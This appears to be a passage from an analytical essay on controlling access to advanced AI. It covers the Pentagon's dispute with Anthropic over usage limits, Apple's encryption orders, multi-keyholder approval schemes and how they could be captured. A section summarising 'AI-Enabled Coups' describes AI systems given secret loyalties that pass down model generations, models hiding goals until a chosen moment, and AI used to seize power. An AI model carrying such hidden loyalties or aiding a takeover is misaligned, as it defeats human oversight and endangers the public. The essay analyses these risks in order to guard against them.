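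### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The company's usage policy for the Pentagon always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. While those limits were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

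That autumn the Pentagon demanded a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for how AI would change surveillance. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The court found that the usage policy was "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model, and it had no technical means of enforcing the two limits apart from any refusals trained into the model. Much of the pressure was therefore over a promise that the Pentagon could have broken without Anthropic noticing.

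At a meeting on 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power over" the department. He threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk or compel it under the Defense Production Act if it did not agree by the Friday deadline described at the start. After Anthropic refused, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it. Anthropic says the label has cost it billions of dollars in business.

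The government's written case relied heavily on the claim that Anthropic had back-door access to models running on military systems and could sabotage them. By August, nobody disputed that Anthropic had no such access. Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. She noted that the government's threat to use the Defense Production Act, which would treat the company as essential to national security, made little sense if officials feared sabotage.

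On 25 September, two of three appeals judges in Washington reached the opposite result about the parallel designation under a different law. They found the Pentagon's decision reasonable and took seriously the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Being unable to interfere helped Anthropic in the California case. A remote lock would have let it enforce its two limits, but would also have given the Washington judges stronger grounds for their concern.

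Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The petition was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably rehear the case because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

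Anthropic's refusal preserved its own rules but did not determine what the military could do with AI. Hegseth said many other suppliers had raised no such concerns. Similarly, the FBI no longer needed Apple's help once a vendor could open the phone. When a government can get a similar capability elsewhere, it has less reason to coerce an authoriser, but the authoriser's refusal also protects the public less.

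### What foreign keyholders, delays and logs would have changed

Apple would have been in a considerably stronger position against the 2016 order if signing an iPhone's operating system had required the agreement of three out of five keyholders, each in a different country. The order would have bound Apple and perhaps the American keyholder, but at least two keyholders elsewhere would also have had to agree. The same requirement would have made every urgent security update depend on people in three countries.

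Foreign keyholders would have helped less in the British case. They could have refused to create a way into users' files, but the government could still have made Apple stop offering the setting in Britain. The Pentagon objected to a veto by an American supplier, so it would have been even less likely to buy a military system that needed signatures from abroad.

A waiting period gives people time to find another solution. The litigation over the San Bernardino phone acted as one, because 34 days passed between the order and the government's announcement that it might not need Apple. Anthropic had only three days to meet Hegseth's deadline. If its contract had required 30 days' notice for changes to the usage policy, the company could not have fully complied in time, but Hegseth could still have punished it for not agreeing to start the process.

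Publicity helped Anthropic find support. Those who filed arguments supporting it in Washington included 149 former judges, retired military officers and employees of OpenAI and Google. But Judge Lin also found that the government was punishing the company for taking its criticism to the press. Because the dispute was already in the newspapers, a log of approvals would have added little.

It would have mattered more in Britain, where companies may not reveal such a notice even to the US Congress, according to FIPR. A keyholder under a similar order could sign without being able to tell the other holders why. If devices refused any software missing from a public log, outsiders would at least see that a new version existed and could inspect it. But they wouldn't see the order behind it, and the log would not have recorded Apple's decision to withdraw a product.

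Governments can also coerce an authoriser into closing a gate. In response to the US directive of June 2026, for example, Anthropic shut off two models for everyone. Under a 3-of-5 rule, a government would have to coerce three holders either to open the gate or to keep it shut. Under a 5-of-5 rule, it would need all five to open the gate but only one to keep it shut. A higher threshold therefore makes it harder for a government to force a gate open but easier to force it shut.

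The location of the machines may matter more than the location of the keyholders. If all the servers are in one country, its government can have them switched off however many keyholders abroad want to approve a request. Running copies in several countries would reduce that risk, but each copy would give thieves another place to attack.

### Who controls the authorisers

Capture can begin with a routine-looking appointment. Suppose five authorisers serve five-year terms, one term ends each year, and any three of the five can approve a request. Someone who gains the power to make appointments will have chosen a majority within three years. If the same person can also dismiss authorisers at will, they can replace a majority in a day. Staggered terms slow capture only if someone else holds the power to remove authorisers early, such as a court that must first find misconduct.

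Money can have the same effect without any dismissals. An authoriser who is paid by the developer or owns its shares has a reason to approve what the developer wants. OpenAI's proposed reviewers for large training runs have this conflict, as described earlier. Government funding would make authorisers depend on the government instead, though a budget fixed for several years would make it harder for the government to punish them for a single decision.

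Anyone who can change the rules can bypass the authorisers. If an administrator can reduce the threshold from three signatures to one, the gate is only as safe as that administrator. The same is true of whoever controls the approved list for attested hardware or the list of locked subjects. Such changes should need at least as many signatures as an ordinary approval. The chip manufacturer is also a possible target, since it could change owners, as StartCom did.

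### The fear of an AI-enabled coup

Capture would matter far more if whoever controlled an AI system could use it to take over a country. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that a small group, or even one person, might be able to do this with AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. They don't suggest that the models of 2025 were good enough.

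They start from the fact that rulers need other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can refuse to carry out orders, and workers can strike, so even a dictator needs many of them to cooperate. AI systems that could do all these jobs would remove that need.

The first of three dangers is that a head of state could insist that military robots and government AI systems obey him personally. Competition between countries might push armed forces to adopt such systems before anyone had built adequate safeguards. A coup might not need many of these systems, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out.

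AI systems could also have secret loyalties. The head of an AI company could have its systems build a next generation that appeared to serve everyone but was loyal to that person. Each generation could pass this loyalty to the next, until some of the systems ran military equipment. Researchers have demonstrated models that hide a goal until a chosen moment, but only in experiments.

The third danger, exclusive access, bears most directly on gates. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate by Epoch, an AI research organisation, that by 2030 the largest AI company will have the equivalent of 100 million H100 chips, doing about 10^23 operations a second in practice. Estimates for a human brain range from 10^13 to 10^17. If AI became as efficient as a brain, the company could run between 1 million and 10 billion copies of an expert, and only a few executives or officials might be able to use them.

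A gate can make insider abuse worse, because it keeps a dangerous capability from the public while the people who run the gate may use the capability themselves, often before any customer has it. OpenAI's staff, for instance, use new models internally before release.

Davidson and colleagues propose that developers' instructions to their models and contracts with governments forbid helping with a coup, and that developers audit models and training data for secret loyalties. Security would have to be strong enough to stop the company's own senior executives from getting an unrestricted model. Developers would also tell outsiders what their models can do and how the company is using its computing power, and would share access with several independent groups.

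Governments would build up enough expertise to oversee developers, and their armed forces would buy AI from several suppliers. No single person would command enough military AI to stage a coup. Governments would also avoid merging the leading AI projects into one unless that was necessary to reduce some other risk.

They admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections on the way to seizing power. They expect terms of service to hold up better if technology enforces them, because a leader could not then remove them alone. The Pentagon dispute concerned the kind of contract rule they recommend, and the government tried to make Anthropic drop it. Anthropic's terms were only contractual, so the dispute doesn't test whether technical enforcement would hold up better.

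Davidson and colleagues are persuasive about what advanced AI would make possible, but they make no claim about how many leaders would attempt a coup. Exclusive access is less likely if several companies stay close in capability. Davidson and colleagues consider the danger serious even then, because each company's executives, and officials with power over several companies, could still misuse what they control. Some of the checks, such as security against a company's own executives, would be worth having to guard against ordinary insider abuse even if no one ever planned a coup.

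### When the outside authorisers have too much power

Moving approval outside the company creates another small group with power over everyone else. If three people can decide which hospitals, firms and armies may use the best AI, others have a strong reason to bribe, threaten or replace them. Baker and colleagues warn that even a system for checking compliance with an AI treaty could centralise information and power. They recommend limiting such a system to very large uses of AI chips and designing it to protect confidential data.

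Responding to the Apple ruling, a British government spokesperson said that matters of public safety should be decided by elected governments and independent judges, "not in the boardrooms of technology companies" (Martin). The same democratic objection applies to a private committee of keyholders, because voters can remove a government that makes bad decisions about AI but can't remove a foreign cryptographer who holds a share of a key.

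The objection is strongest when authorisers can use the capability or choose who gets it first. It is weaker when they can only refuse requests, because they cannot then turn the model against anyone. Refusals can still do serious harm, for example if a hospital is refused help finding flaws in its software and a criminal finds them first. The authorisers would therefore need a narrow list of subjects, a duty to give reasons and someone to hear appeals. Whoever heard the appeals would hold much of the power, so appointments to that body would need the same protection.

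Sharing access more widely prevents a monopoly but increases the risk of leaks. Davidson and colleagues want several independent groups to have the most advanced capabilities. Each group given a capability such as finding software exploits adds staff, passwords and computers to defend. A developer could reduce this risk by keeping the model on its own guarded servers and letting outside groups use it there, but the developer could then cut them off.

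### Protections that conflict

A hospital under attack is hurt more by a high approval threshold than by a long list of keyholders, which doesn't necessarily slow the gate down. Suppose each of five keyholders independently has an 80 per cent chance of answering an urgent request within an hour. The chance that at least three answer in time is about 94 per cent. Requiring four lowers this to 74 per cent, and requiring all five lowers it to 33 per cent.

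But adding keyholders from different countries and institutions, which does most to prevent coercion, will probably lower that 80 per cent, because they sleep at different hours and each may need legal advice before signing. If each answered within the hour only half the time, a 3-of-5 scheme would succeed in 50 per cent of urgent cases. Approving defenders in advance avoids some of the wait, but then the keyholders cannot judge the particular emergency.

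Keeping keyholders' names secret can protect them from threats, because criminals and foreign agencies have to work harder to find them. But outsiders then can't check whether several of them work for the same company or owe their jobs to the same minister. One compromise would be to publish which institutions appoint the keyholders but keep their names private. This would give them little protection from the government of the country where they live, which can probably find out who they are.

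Britain's rules show the harm secrecy can do when a government uses coercion. Officials refused for almost two years to confirm that the notice to Apple existed, and Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge* notes that companies that receive such notices are under gagging orders. The tribunal found that adversaries would learn nothing from confirmation that they couldn't learn elsewhere. There can be good reasons to hide an approval's details, such as an unpatched flaw in a hospital's system, but they rarely justify hiding that an approval or order exists. Cryptographic logs designed for sealed court orders can reveal that one exists while keeping its details secret, provided the law allows it to be logged.

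The hardest choice is whether to let anyone update the rules. The developer of an attested system has to be able to withdraw a flawed program, and chip regulators have to respond to new ways of cheating. But governments will demand the power to update, and anyone trying to capture the gate will want it too. In 2016, for example, the FBI could ask Apple for new software only because Apple's phones were built to accept it.

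If nobody can change a rule, coercing people to change it won't work, but any mistakes in the rule are permanent. An AI chip that permanently allowed training runs below a fixed size would become a weaker safeguard each time researchers found a way to train a dangerous model with less computation. A chip that permanently blocked work on a subject might block the defensive work that people later needed most.

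Designers could require more signatures and a public waiting period to loosen a restriction, while letting a small group tighten one at once in an emergency. This would allow a fast response to a newly discovered danger, but it would also help a government that wanted the gate shut, as one did in June 2026. An emergency closure could therefore expire after a couple of weeks unless a larger group renewed it. However, the gate would reopen during a real danger if the larger group could not agree in time.
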